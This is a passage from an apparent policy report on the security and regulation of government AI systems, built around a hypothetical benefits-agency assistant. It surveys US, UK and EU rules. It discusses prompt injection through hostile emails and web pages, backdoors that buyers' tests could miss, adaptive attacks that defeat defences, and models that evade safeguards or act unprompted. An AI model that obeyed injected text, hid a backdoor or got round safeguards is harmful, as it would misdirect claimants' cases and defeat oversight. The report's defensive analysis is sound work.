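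The two claims can both be partly right because they concern different moments. Once a copy of the weights is running on a closed government network, the vendor cannot access it, provided that Anthropic described the set-up correctly. But the vendor decides how to train the next version, and the backdoor experiments show that a buyer's tests could miss a deliberate change. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic has ever made such a change. The vendor can also stop supplying new versions, which leaves the buyer with a working model that gradually becomes outdated.

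The benefits agency is in a weaker position than the Pentagon because it uses a hosted model. Its vendor could change the model, tighten a filter or close the account from its own offices, and might do so for ordinary reasons such as a missed payment. The agency can reduce this dependence by signing a contract that requires notice of changes, keeping a tested fallback model whose weights it holds, and making sure caseworkers can still answer the mail by hand.

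### How well people catch the model's mistakes

Officials often respond to worries about AI by promising that a person will check its output. GAO's expert panel on small business programmes said human review can reduce some of the risks. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) relies on human review without measuring it.

VA gives its clinicians two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and lets them enter patients' information. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that staff had shared 135 prompts in an internal app, of which 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes. VA treats a separate tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes as high-impact AI, which requires testing, monitoring and human oversight. It did not apply those safeguards to the chat tools, although many of the shared prompts were for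 similar work. VA's leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text rather than find existing pages.

VA can't identify which records its staff wrote with AI. The inspectors searched its patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. The form had no category for AI, and a manager may file an AI error under its result instead, so the search doesn't show whether AI has caused harm. Being unable to identify these records is also a security problem. If someone planted false instructions in a document that clinicians often summarise with AI, VA couldn't quickly find the records that the summaries had corrupted.

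The department agreed with two of the inspectors' recommendations and in principle with the third, and aims to finish the work by April 2027. The finding that neither chat tool could search the web was out of date by the time of publication. The review ended in February, and VA has since said that Copilot Chat can now search the web. A tool that handles patients' information may therefore also read web pages written by outsiders, and the inspectors did not examine that combination.

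Reviewers have more to find than they may expect. The VA inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the output was invented, and 44% of the inventions were serious enough to affect a patient's care if nobody corrected them. If those figures apply to each sentence, about 0.66% of sentences contain a serious invention. For a note of 40 sentences, and treating errors as independent,

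P(at least one serious invention) = 1 − (1 − 0.0066)^40 ≈ 23%

Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, so the true share of affected notes is likely lower. The model also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences. A reviewer can check a claim in the draft against the source, but she can find an omission only by reading the whole source, and then the tool has saved her little time.

Experiments suggest that a wrong suggestion can be worse than no suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023, *Radiology*) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to grade, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. The numbers don't carry over to benefits letters, but since even experienced radiologists were affected, a caseworker with a long queue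 probably would be too. An attacker who hijacked the assistant would also try to make the draft look normal, whereas the wrong suggestions in the study were not designed to fool anyone.

The benefits agency can measure how often its caseworkers catch wrong drafts. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by showing them fake images of weapons among the real bags. The agency could put 50 deliberately wrong drafts into the queue each month and use code to block any that a caseworker approves before they reach a claimant. If caseworkers caught 40 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between about 67% and 89%. If the rate fell as the queue grew, managers could estimate how many drafts one person can check properly.

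### Controls on people

Seven controls from SP 800-53 cover most of these cases, and NIST's starting set for a moderate system includes all of them.

| Control | What it requires | For the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Officials approve accounts, review them and close them promptly | Remove contractors' accounts on the day that their work ends |
| AC-5, separation of duties | No one person controls every step of a sensitive process | Whoever edits the system instructions can't edit the logs |
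| AC-6, least privilege | People get only the access that their work needs | Caseworkers can't read one another's prompts |
| PS-3, personnel screening | The agency screens people before it gives them access | Finish the checks before opening bulk case files to anyone |
| PS-7, external personnel security | Outside staff meet the agency's personnel rules, and the agency checks | Name the vendor's support staff and subcontractors in scope |
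| AU-6, audit record review, analysis and reporting | Staff examine the logs for signs of misuse | Review unusual searches as well as failed logins |
| AT-3, role-based training | People learn the security duties of their role before they start | Teach reviewers how injected text can distort a summary |

The Treasury bureau had versions of several of these controls in writing, but its officials did not verify that each step had happened before the next one began. The account system could check this automatically by blocking account creation until it has the signed rules, the training record and the screening result. For AT-3, Congress has specifically required the Pentagon to add AI to its cybersecurity training (Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026)).

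AU-6 is the hardest of the seven to do well. Suppose supervisors read a random 1% of prompts, and a caseworker uses the assistant to look up 20 people she knows. The chance that supervisors see any of those prompts is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, and a single prompt with a name in it would look like ordinary work. The agency would do better to have a program compare every file the assistant opened for her with the claims on her list. This only works if the log records which caseworker asked, as well as the assistant's own account.

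## What United States rules require and whom they bind

FISMA and a federal standard based on it require civilian agencies to use the controls in SP 800-53. Of the texts on AI that the government has issued since 2025, some bind agencies, some bind the companies that sell to them, and some are not binding.

A statute binds whoever Congress names in it until Congress changes it. An executive order binds the agencies under the president, and a later president can cancel it. Trump cancelled Biden's 2023 order on AI the day he returned to office. Agencies must also follow memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and FISMA lets CISA issue binding operational directives to civilian agencies. A contract clause binds the company that signs the contract, and a programme's rules bind companies that want its approval. Guidance is voluntary unless a law, an order or a contract makes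 it compulsory.

| Text | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA (statute) | Agency heads | Inspectors general, OMB | Critical reports | In force |
| Defence authorization act for 2026 (statute) | The defence secretary, and contractors once he changes the contract rules | Congress's defence committees | Hearings, or limits on funds | In force since December 2025 |
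| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | The White House | Pressure from above, since nobody can sue under it | In force |
| Directive 26-04 | Civilian agencies | CISA | CISA's 2021 directive set no penalty for lateness | In force, with repair deadlines from 7 December |
| OMB M-25-21, M-25-22 and M-26-04 | Agencies | OMB | An agency must stop using high-impact AI that falls short | Issued in 2025 |
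| GSA's AI clause (contract) | Companies that sell language-model systems through GSA | The contracting officer | Suspension or termination | In effect since 19 October |
| FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules | Cloud providers that want certification | FedRAMP and independent assessors | Loss of certification | Final for Classes A to C |
| CMMC (defence contractor certification) | Defence contractors | Mostly the contractors themselves | Loss of eligibility for contracts | Second phase suspended |
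| NIST's AI overlays and Cyber AI Profile | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | Overlays unfinished, profile issued as a preliminary draft |

Companies face the harsher penalties. A provider can lose a certificate or a contract, while an agency mostly risks a bad report.

### Orders and memoranda for civilian agencies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave CISA 30 days to issue directives that speed up the defence of civilian networks. The Treasury had the same time to form a clearinghouse through which government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and releasing patches. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count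 as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models.

None of these tasks specifically addresses attacks on an agency's own AI. The order is mostly about the use of AI to attack computer networks, so it would not require anyone to test the benefits assistant against hostile emails.

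The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found several weak points in July. The order does not define a covered frontier model, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. If major developers decline to take part, the government will not see their models early. If they take part, federal systems will hold sensitive details about many models in one place, giving attackers a new target. Although participation is voluntary, the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

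CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 eight days after the order. It uses the four criteria described earlier (public exposure, known exploitation, ease of automation and technical impact). An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of them, compared with a past average of two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). If a flaw meets all four, the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has got in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

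CISA tried the criteria on the flaws at one large civilian agency. About 1% needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. An agency with more public websites would presumably have more urgent flaws. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline. A Verizon report cited by CyberScoop gives some support for his doubt. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in that catalogue, taking a median of 43 days. Those figures cover organisations in general, and agencies may do better because the directives bind them.

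Agencies that miss deadlines appear to face little penalty. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that CISA's 2021 directive on exploited flaws required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines. The new directive does not apply to contractors, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), but CISA has told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems. The benefits agency's contractor will therefore have a three-day deadline only if the agency writes one into the contract.

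OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers the AI that agencies use. It adds duties for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, make sure a person can intervene, and give the public a way to appeal. If the agency can't do all this, it must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

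The benefits assistant probably counts as high-impact AI because, although a caseworker approves every change to payments, she reads the model's summary first. An agency that wanted to avoid the resulting duties could argue that the decision is based on her judgement rather than the summary. The Department of Veterans Affairs made a similar choice about its clinicians' chat tools. Even when the memorandum applies, its tests mainly check whether the system does its job, and it sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

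Two other memoranda cover AI purchases. M-25-22, also from April 2025, requires agencies to put certain terms in AI contracts, including a ban on training commercial models with the agency's non-public data unless the agency consents. OMB issued M-26-04 in December 2025 to make models truthful and politically neutral. It requires agencies to obtain documents about the language models they buy, such as the acceptable-use policy and the model card, which summarizes how the developer trained and tested the model and where the model performs badly. A model card may also report jailbreak tests, which give a buyer some security information, but only about the version the developer tested.

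### GSA's contract clause

GSA turned the general instructions in M-25-22 into contract language. It released the first draft in March 2026 through a routine update of its supplier contracts instead of formal rulemaking (Sheppard Mullin, *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, 2026). That draft would have banned AI components that non-US companies had made, developed or controlled. GSA dropped the ban in a second draft in June, took more comments, and issued the clause on 28 September.

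GSA's AI acquisition policy is a class deviation, meaning that GSA has decided to depart from its own published regulation for a whole category of contracts. Some law firms call it a final rule, including in Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes it as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule, which would require public comment. It still binds companies that sign contracts containing it. It applies to solicitations that GSA issues from 19 October and to the resulting contracts, and contracting officers may add it to older contracts.

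The clause applies to a contract only if the government is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It does not normally cover a contractor that uses a chatbot for its own paperwork, or a product in which the model is incidental.

Several of its duties address weaknesses described in earlier sections:

| Duty | Weakness it addresses | What it leaves open |
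|---|---|---|
| Keep government data on agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services, logically separate from other customers' data | Leaks through the servers | Customers may still share chips |
| Don't train models on government data without express permission | Models that repeat real case files | The agency has to judge when permission is safe |
| Report security incidents within 72 hours of discovery, with daily updates | Breaches that the agency can't see | Incidents that nobody discovers |
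| Give notice within seven days of a material change that weakens guardrails or performance | A new model behind the same interface | The contractor judges what is material |
| Provide a summary of recorded steps and an audit trail | Actions by a hijacked agent | The summary does not explain the model's internal reasoning |
| Disclose changes made to a model for a foreign government | Deliberate alteration of the model | The contractor may not know of them |

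The duty to report changes is probably the most useful one for the benefits agency, but it works only if the vendor notices that a new model is worse. Unless the vendor tests each version against emails containing injected instructions, it may find nothing to report, so the agency still needs its own tests.

The clause also protects what GSA calls government usage context, which is information that arises from the government's use of AI and reveals how the government works, even if only when several pieces are combined. For example, a vendor's usage statistics might reveal that one benefits office had suddenly begun asking about a particular kind of fraud. According to Mondaq, the definition of data outputs excludes metadata and logs. This could be a problem because logs may contain claimants' letters. The letters should still count as data inputs wherever the vendor stores them, but an agency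 would be wise to say so in its contract.

According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the prime contractor is responsible for complying with the clause even if another company owns the model. It must use its best efforts to vet subcontractors, and must pass some duties on to those that handle government data. The benefits agency's contractor would therefore need the model vendor to promise to report incidents quickly. If the vendor finds a breach on Monday and tells the contractor on Friday, the contractor's 72 hours presumably begin on Friday.

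Models whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data are exempt from the duties on foreign control that contractors pass down the supply chain. Those duties still apply to open-weight models, for which the developer publishes only the weights, and many popular downloadable models are of this kind. A developer that published its weights two years ago may have no contract with anyone and no reason to sign one now.

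The government can suspend use of the model at any time, and the contracting officer can end the contract. If the contractor is at fault, it is liable for the cost of shutting the system down, up to 25% of the order's value. The clause covers only purchases through GSA. An agency that signed its own contract with a model vendor would have to negotiate similar terms itself.

### FedRAMP's classes and indicators

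FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June and opened the full 20x route to applicants in August. By early November, nearly 100 companies had entered the pipeline, according to MeriTalk. The counts below for FedRAMP's four classes come from Will (2026), *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

| Class | Closest old level | 20x certificates in early November 2026 |
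|---|---|---|
| A | None (a new entry level) | 7 |
| B | Low | 12, all from the pilot |
| C | Moderate | 1 under the full rules, and about 14 from the pilot |
| D | High | None |

Perplexity, which combines a language model with live web search, received the first full Class C certificate. OpenAI's ChatGPT service still has a pilot certificate, and the final rules require more evidence than the pilot did. An agency that relied on the ChatGPT certificate in the spring should ask when the service will meet the final rules.

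Under the older route, a provider describes in writing how it meets each control, while under 20x it supplies measurements called Key Security Indicators. For example, instead of a paragraph about strong passwords, a provider might now have to supply a current count of the accounts that lack a second login step. This is an improvement because a paragraph can stay the same for a year while the accounts change.

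The indicators measure how well a company runs its cloud service, in areas such as logins, logging and recovery from failure. They are less informative about how the model behaves. Perplexity's search runs inside the certified environment, but a hostile instruction on a web page the search finds would still reach the model. The agency has to consider that risk when it makes its own authorisation decision.

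The lack of Class D certificates would matter to the benefits agency if secret addresses in its files gave its system a high rating. The agency could not yet find a model service that FedRAMP had certified at that level through 20x, so it would have to look for one approved through the older, slower route.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its control overlays for AI the Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). They cover five use cases: language-model assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers who build the models.

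All of this work is still in draft. NIST (2026) set out its plan in January in an annotated outline, which precedes a full draft. Public drafts of an overview report and the volume on predictive AI were due by 30 June, but the project page listed neither when NIST updated it in October. NIST plans to draft the other volumes, on generative AI, developers and agents, through 2026 and 2027, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. The benefits agency mainly needs the volumes on generative AI and agents, which are scheduled after the late volume on predictive AI.

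The outline for predictive AI uses two example systems, one that predicts equipment failure from sensor readings and one that scores job applicants from their CVs. The second takes input from the public, so an applicant could try an evasion attack. NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, leaves out the controls that a moderate-impact system should already have, and adapts the rest to the example.

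NIST's overlay may include CA-8 on penetration testing and SR-4 on provenance, two controls that the benefits agency would otherwise have had to choose itself. But the overlay is based on a moderate rating, so an agency with a high-rated system would need to redo some of the matching.

The summary table in the outline lists eleven example controls. NIST proposes extra explanation for all eleven and a specific setting for one, RA-5 on vulnerability scanning, but does not reword any of the requirements. These are only examples, and NIST has invited suggestions for new controls. But if the pattern holds, the overlays will mostly help agencies apply existing controls to AI. That would help an assessor who does not know what least privilege means for a model, but it would not settle what counts as a valid letter under SI-10.

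The separate Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk, to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST issued a preliminary draft in December 2025 and discussed it at a workshop the following month.

Agencies can ignore both documents without breaking a rule, at least until OMB or a contract makes them mandatory. GSA's clause shows how a contract can do this, because it uses a list of activities in NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to define the work that makes a subcontractor responsible.

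### The Defense Department and its contractors

Congress has written more specific AI security rules for the Pentagon than for civilian agencies. Most are in the defence authorization act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025.

Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity and governance policy for all the AI in the department. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy must cover data poisoning, jailbreaks, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access.

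Section 1513 requires the defence secretary to develop a security framework for the AI that the department buys, and then to change its contract rules so that contractors have to follow it. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI. The framework protects weights, source code, training data and the software that testers use to evaluate a model. Its strictest requirements are meant for the most capable models, which the most skilled attackers are most likely to want, and should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

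The secretary must also weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Congress did not say how to compare the two, so a secretary who cares mostly about speed could adopt very weak rules without breaking the law.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the department only had to send Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026. The law does not require the department to publish that report, so outsiders might not notice if it were late.

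Section 1532 bans the department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and developers linked to China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The secretary can grant waivers case by case, for example for research or counterterrorism. The ban depends on a model's origin, not on how well it resists attack. CAISI's tests gave good reasons to avoid the DeepSeek models, but CAISI also found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. However, a model that resists hijacking could still contain a backdoor, and a ban based on origin is easier to enforce than a testing requirement. The benefits agency is civilian, so section 1532 does not bind it.

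Congress intended section 1513 to build on existing programmes, especially the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether contractors protect the sensitive but unclassified information that the department sends them. In its first phase, contractors assess themselves. The second phase would have added outside assessors from 10 November 2026, but the department suspended it in July, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Self-assessments and some government-led assessments continue, using NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, a standard for contractors' systems.

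A task force is now reviewing the whole programme. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the task force received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. The responses are weak evidence of contractors' views in general, because those who found the programme expensive had the most reason to write. The suspension is likely to delay section 1513 too, since officials can hardly extend a programme while redesigning it. CMMC grew out of the 2020 defence act and took years to come into effect.

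A Senate bill, S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would go further than these sections. Its sponsors are Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. These companies would have to report who can access their model weights, any theft or sabotage, and any cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability. At least every 90 days, they would also have to certify that the information was still accurate. The department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the regulations.

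The bill had no legal force when Vincent described it in October, but such bills often become law as part of the annual defence act.

### National security systems

A national security system handles classified information or supports intelligence work, military command, weapons, or other tasks critical to military or intelligence missions. Payroll and similar office systems are excluded unless they are classified. The Committee on National Security Systems, a group of officials from several departments, sets the minimum rules for national security systems, and the NSA has the leading technical role. CISA's directives and the OMB memoranda on AI do not cover these systems.

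The committee uses the SP 800-53 catalogue, but its rules give each system separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability instead of a single rating set by the highest of the three. A classified version of the benefits assistant might need the strictest controls against leaks and only the lightest against downtime, whereas the civilian method would require high controls for both.

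The June executive order gave the committee 30 days to make cyber defence a priority but named no particular measure. Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which promotes AI for national security work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and requires senior officials to work with industry to improve the security of data centres and advanced AI.

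Congress also set duties in the 2026 defence act. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for the publicly available models that intelligence agencies use in classified settings. Section 6604 calls for guidelines to remove DeepSeek from those agencies' systems.

These rules are becoming more important because the department agreed in May with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their models on classified networks. The public will see less of how well the rules work there. An inspector general can publish a finding that 73 of the Department of Agriculture's AI uses lacked authorisation, but a similar finding about an intelligence system would probably be secret.

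### The dispute over binding rules

The senators argue that the government needs information that only the vendors have. Banks says his bill would give the Pentagon the visibility it needs to stop insider threats, and Gillibrand says the department is deploying powerful AI without sensible safeguards. Their case is strongest for hosted models, because the benefits agency cannot see who has copied the vendor's weights or whether a former employee still has a password, and testing from outside would not reveal either.

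Voluntary arrangements cover only the companies that agree to them, and those may be the careful ones. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether to keep relying on them or to require tests of some models before release. The assessors who would have checked contractors under CMMC also want something firmer than self-assessment, and asked the department how it would prove that companies follow the rules. Their question is fair, although they would earn money from the checks.

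The administration argues in its June order that burdensome regulation would stifle the industry that keeps the United States ahead. Companies that sell to the government object more narrowly to cost and scope. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents such companies, said in August that GSA's draft clause departed from normal commercial terms and would work against the administration's own wish to buy commercial AI. It also said that the phrase "processed by" a language model could cover far too much. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), another trade group, welcomed several other changes but asked for a phased timetable and said that developers of open-weight models could not meet the duties that contractors would have to pass on to them. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also raised objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according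 to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

GSA accepted much of this criticism. It replaced the broad phrase about processing with a "material feature" test, and subcontractors now have duties only if they handle government data. Some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). The companies had shown that the draft was poorly targeted, which supports consulting before writing a binding rule but doesn't justify having no rule.

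Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, raises the more serious objection that compliance is not the same as security. She says an assessment shows how a contractor was doing on one day, while attacks keep changing. The adaptive attacks that broke published defences against prompt injection support her point. A rule that required agencies to install one of those defences, or to score below some percentage on a fixed test, would have given them a lasting false sense of safety.

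Her objection applies much less to continuing duties. The 90-day certification in the Senate bill, the 72-hour reports in GSA's clause and FedRAMP's indicators all require companies to keep supplying information. These duties do not depend on anyone knowing the best defence, and they are the best justified of the binding rules. They would be stronger if they also required companies to report how they tested each new model against adaptive attacks and which attacks succeeded.

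Contract size is a poor guide to which companies should have these duties. The Senate's $100 million threshold would cover the largest developers, which have the most valuable weights and probably the best security teams. The benefits agency's contractor might earn only $2 million, but it holds thousands of real case files, can alter the fine-tuning examples and wrote the code that connects the model to the case records. The bill would not cover that contractor even if the agency were part of the Pentagon.

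## Rules in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia

A company that sells AI to a US agency finds most of its security duties in the contract. If the benefits agency were British, its main AI security text would be a voluntary code. In an EU country, it would face a binding law whose main duties do not yet apply. In Australia, it would use a government security manual that already has controls written for AI.

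### The British code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. The government wrote it partly as a draft for an international standard and took it to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 and adopted the text that December as a European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any that conflicted with it.

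The code and the standard share 13 principles and most of their wording. The principles cover a system's life from design through development, deployment and maintenance to disposal. ETSI (2025) counted 72 items under them in its announcement of the April version. The text uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but neither is binding on an organisation that has not adopted the text or promised in a contract to follow it.

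An organisation's duties depend on its roles, and it can have several. The company that made the benefits agency's model is a developer. The contractor is also a developer because it adapts the model, and it is a system operator too if it installs the assistant under contract. The agency is a system operator and the data custodian of the old case emails, and its caseworkers are end-users.

The role of claimants is less clear. The term "affected entities" seems meant for them, but it covers people who are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. A woman whose payments depend on the assistant's summary is directly affected. The drafters probably meant people affected indirectly, but ETSI kept the wording. Developers and operators should help end-users and affected entities after a security incident, and a strict reading could leave claimants out.

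Each of the five parts gets at least one specific requirement:

| Part | Required by the standard | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Design it to withstand attacks, and test it before release | Use independent testers |
| Training pipeline | Record how the developer obtained public training data, and publish hashes of any model components it shares | Record the address and date of each page collected |
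| Inference infrastructure | Give confidential weights "proportionate" protection, and prepare plans for incidents and recovery | Make cloud contracts support these duties |
| API integration | Give the AI only the permissions it needs on other systems, and control attacks through any API offered to customers | Offer customers previews and fixed versions when a model changes |
| Human access | Train staff for their roles, and log what users do | Analyse the logs, and record changes to system prompts |

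The standard is most precise about the training pipeline. Because developers usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all, it concentrates on records that would let them check later whether a reported attack reached their data. It is least precise about the servers, and has no provisions specifically for customers who share a chip, although the container escapes showed that such sharing is a serious weakness.

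The split between requirements and recommendations is odd in places. An operator must keep logs but is only advised to read them. It must also tell users before it updates a model, but the developer is only advised to test a major update as if it were a new model. The British agency could therefore meet the notice requirement for a new model that nobody had tested against hostile emails.

The requirement to withstand attacks has no threshold, and the experiments with adaptive attacks suggest that no developer could fully meet the requirement. ETSI accepts in the same text that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls they have. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on checking conformity, but an assessor still has to judge how much resistance is enough.

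### How British departments are assured

The UK government's GovAssure checks, launched in April 2023, are compulsory for departments, though they were not designed for AI. They apply to critical systems that hold information marked OFFICIAL, the lowest of the UK's three classifications, and do not cover systems at SECRET or above.

The Government Security Group's *GovAssure guidance* describes five stages. A department lists its essential services, then identifies the systems they rely on and sets each a baseline or enhanced target. It assesses those systems itself. A reviewer then checks the evidence and writes a report, which the department uses to draw up an improvement plan. The main departments and operators of critical national infrastructure must use an independent assessor, while other bodies can use peer review.

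The standard for assessment is the NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, which has 14 principles and 41 outcomes. One sign of bad practice is normally enough for an outcome to count as "not achieved". Several outcomes are general but would still affect the benefits assistant. The agency would have to verify and authorise automated functions as well as people, and reassess risk when it introduces a new technology. It would fail the outcome on assurance if it accepted vendors' claims without checking them.

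Waller (2025), in *Introducing the Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, written for the security company NCC Group, describes the framework as expecting organisations to be able to see what automated systems decide, rather than giving them a checklist for AI. GovAssure therefore sets general duties for all five parts. The assistant might not be reviewed at all if the agency didn't list it among the systems that its essential services rely on. A review of the case records should cover the assistant because it is connected to them, but only if the reviewer follows that connection.

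The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in January 2025 that the scheme's assessors had examined 58 critical systems in the first year and found significant gaps. The weak areas included asset management, monitoring and response planning, as Deployflow's *UK Public Sector AI Delivery* also notes. An agency that doesn't know which systems it has will probably not know which AI connectors its staff have added. The published results do not cover AI systems separately, and no published audit appears to have tested a government AI system against the code.

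The results of each review go to the Government Cyber Unit, according to *Cybersecurity* (Murray, 2025), a technology minister's written answer to Parliament. In May 2026 another member asked whether Murray's department had assessed requirements for independent assurance and red-team testing when government buys AI. On 11 June Murray cited the ETSI standard, the security schedules in government contracts, GovAssure and a programme of red teaming on critical government assets. He mentioned no test that an AI product must pass before a department buys it, but said the government was considering more specific assurance for products. The binding text for a British contractor is therefore likely to be the security schedule in its contract, and the code matters mainly if the contract refers to it.

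### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies directly in every member state and regulates AI mainly by use. It excludes systems that governments use only for defence, the military or national security. Article 15 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Their defences must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components used in training (model poisoning), inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples) and confidentiality attacks, which presumably include extracting training data or copying a model through its answers. Article 15 also mentions "model flaws" without explaining them.

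The specific requirements therefore cover the model and the training pipeline. The list does not name prompt injection but should cover it, because a hostile email is an input designed to make the model err. Only the general duty to resist outsiders covers the servers, the staff accounts and the API connections that make such an email dangerous. Because of the words "where appropriate", a provider could argue that it needed no defence against poisoning.

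The Act requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults under paragraph 4, and to attacks under paragraph 5. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that machine-learning research on robustness covers unwanted changes in a model's output from either cause. Separating them makes sense for testing, because badly scanned letters will mislead the benefits assistant at a fairly steady rate, while an attacker will keep looking for a letter that works.

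The EU AI Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy and, under Article 13, the level of cybersecurity they tested. It gives no unit for that level. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other performance measures, but it doesn't list cybersecurity among them. One provider could therefore report an attack success rate from a fixed public list of attacks and another the result of an adaptive test, and a public buyer could mistake the worse product for the better one.

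Article 55 requires makers of the largest general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to test their models against attacks and adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. This is the Act's clearest protection against theft of the weights, but it doesn't cover a smaller model that an agency runs as a fallback. Makers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules for general-purpose models, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

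### High-risk government uses and who answers for them

An annex to the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, many of them in government, including policing, migration and asylum, courts, education, hiring, running critical infrastructure and deciding who gets public benefits. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, but never a system that profiles people.

The benefits assistant uses personal data to work out what a claimant's reduced hours mean for her payments. That probably counts as profiling, even if an agency claims that the assistant only prepares the caseworker's decision. An assistant that only told people which form to use would fall outside the high-risk list.

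The Act gives most duties to the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A public body that buys a finished product is a "deployer" and has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Public bodies must also register their use of most high-risk systems and assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. These duties would help in investigating an attack, but none requires the deployer to test for one.

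The benefits agency would probably be a provider as well, because it commissioned the assistant for its own use. ETSI notes that an operator can become a provider by changing a system. Article 15 could therefore directly bind an agency that thinks of itself as a customer. A provider that breaks the article risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

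### Later dates and a missing standard

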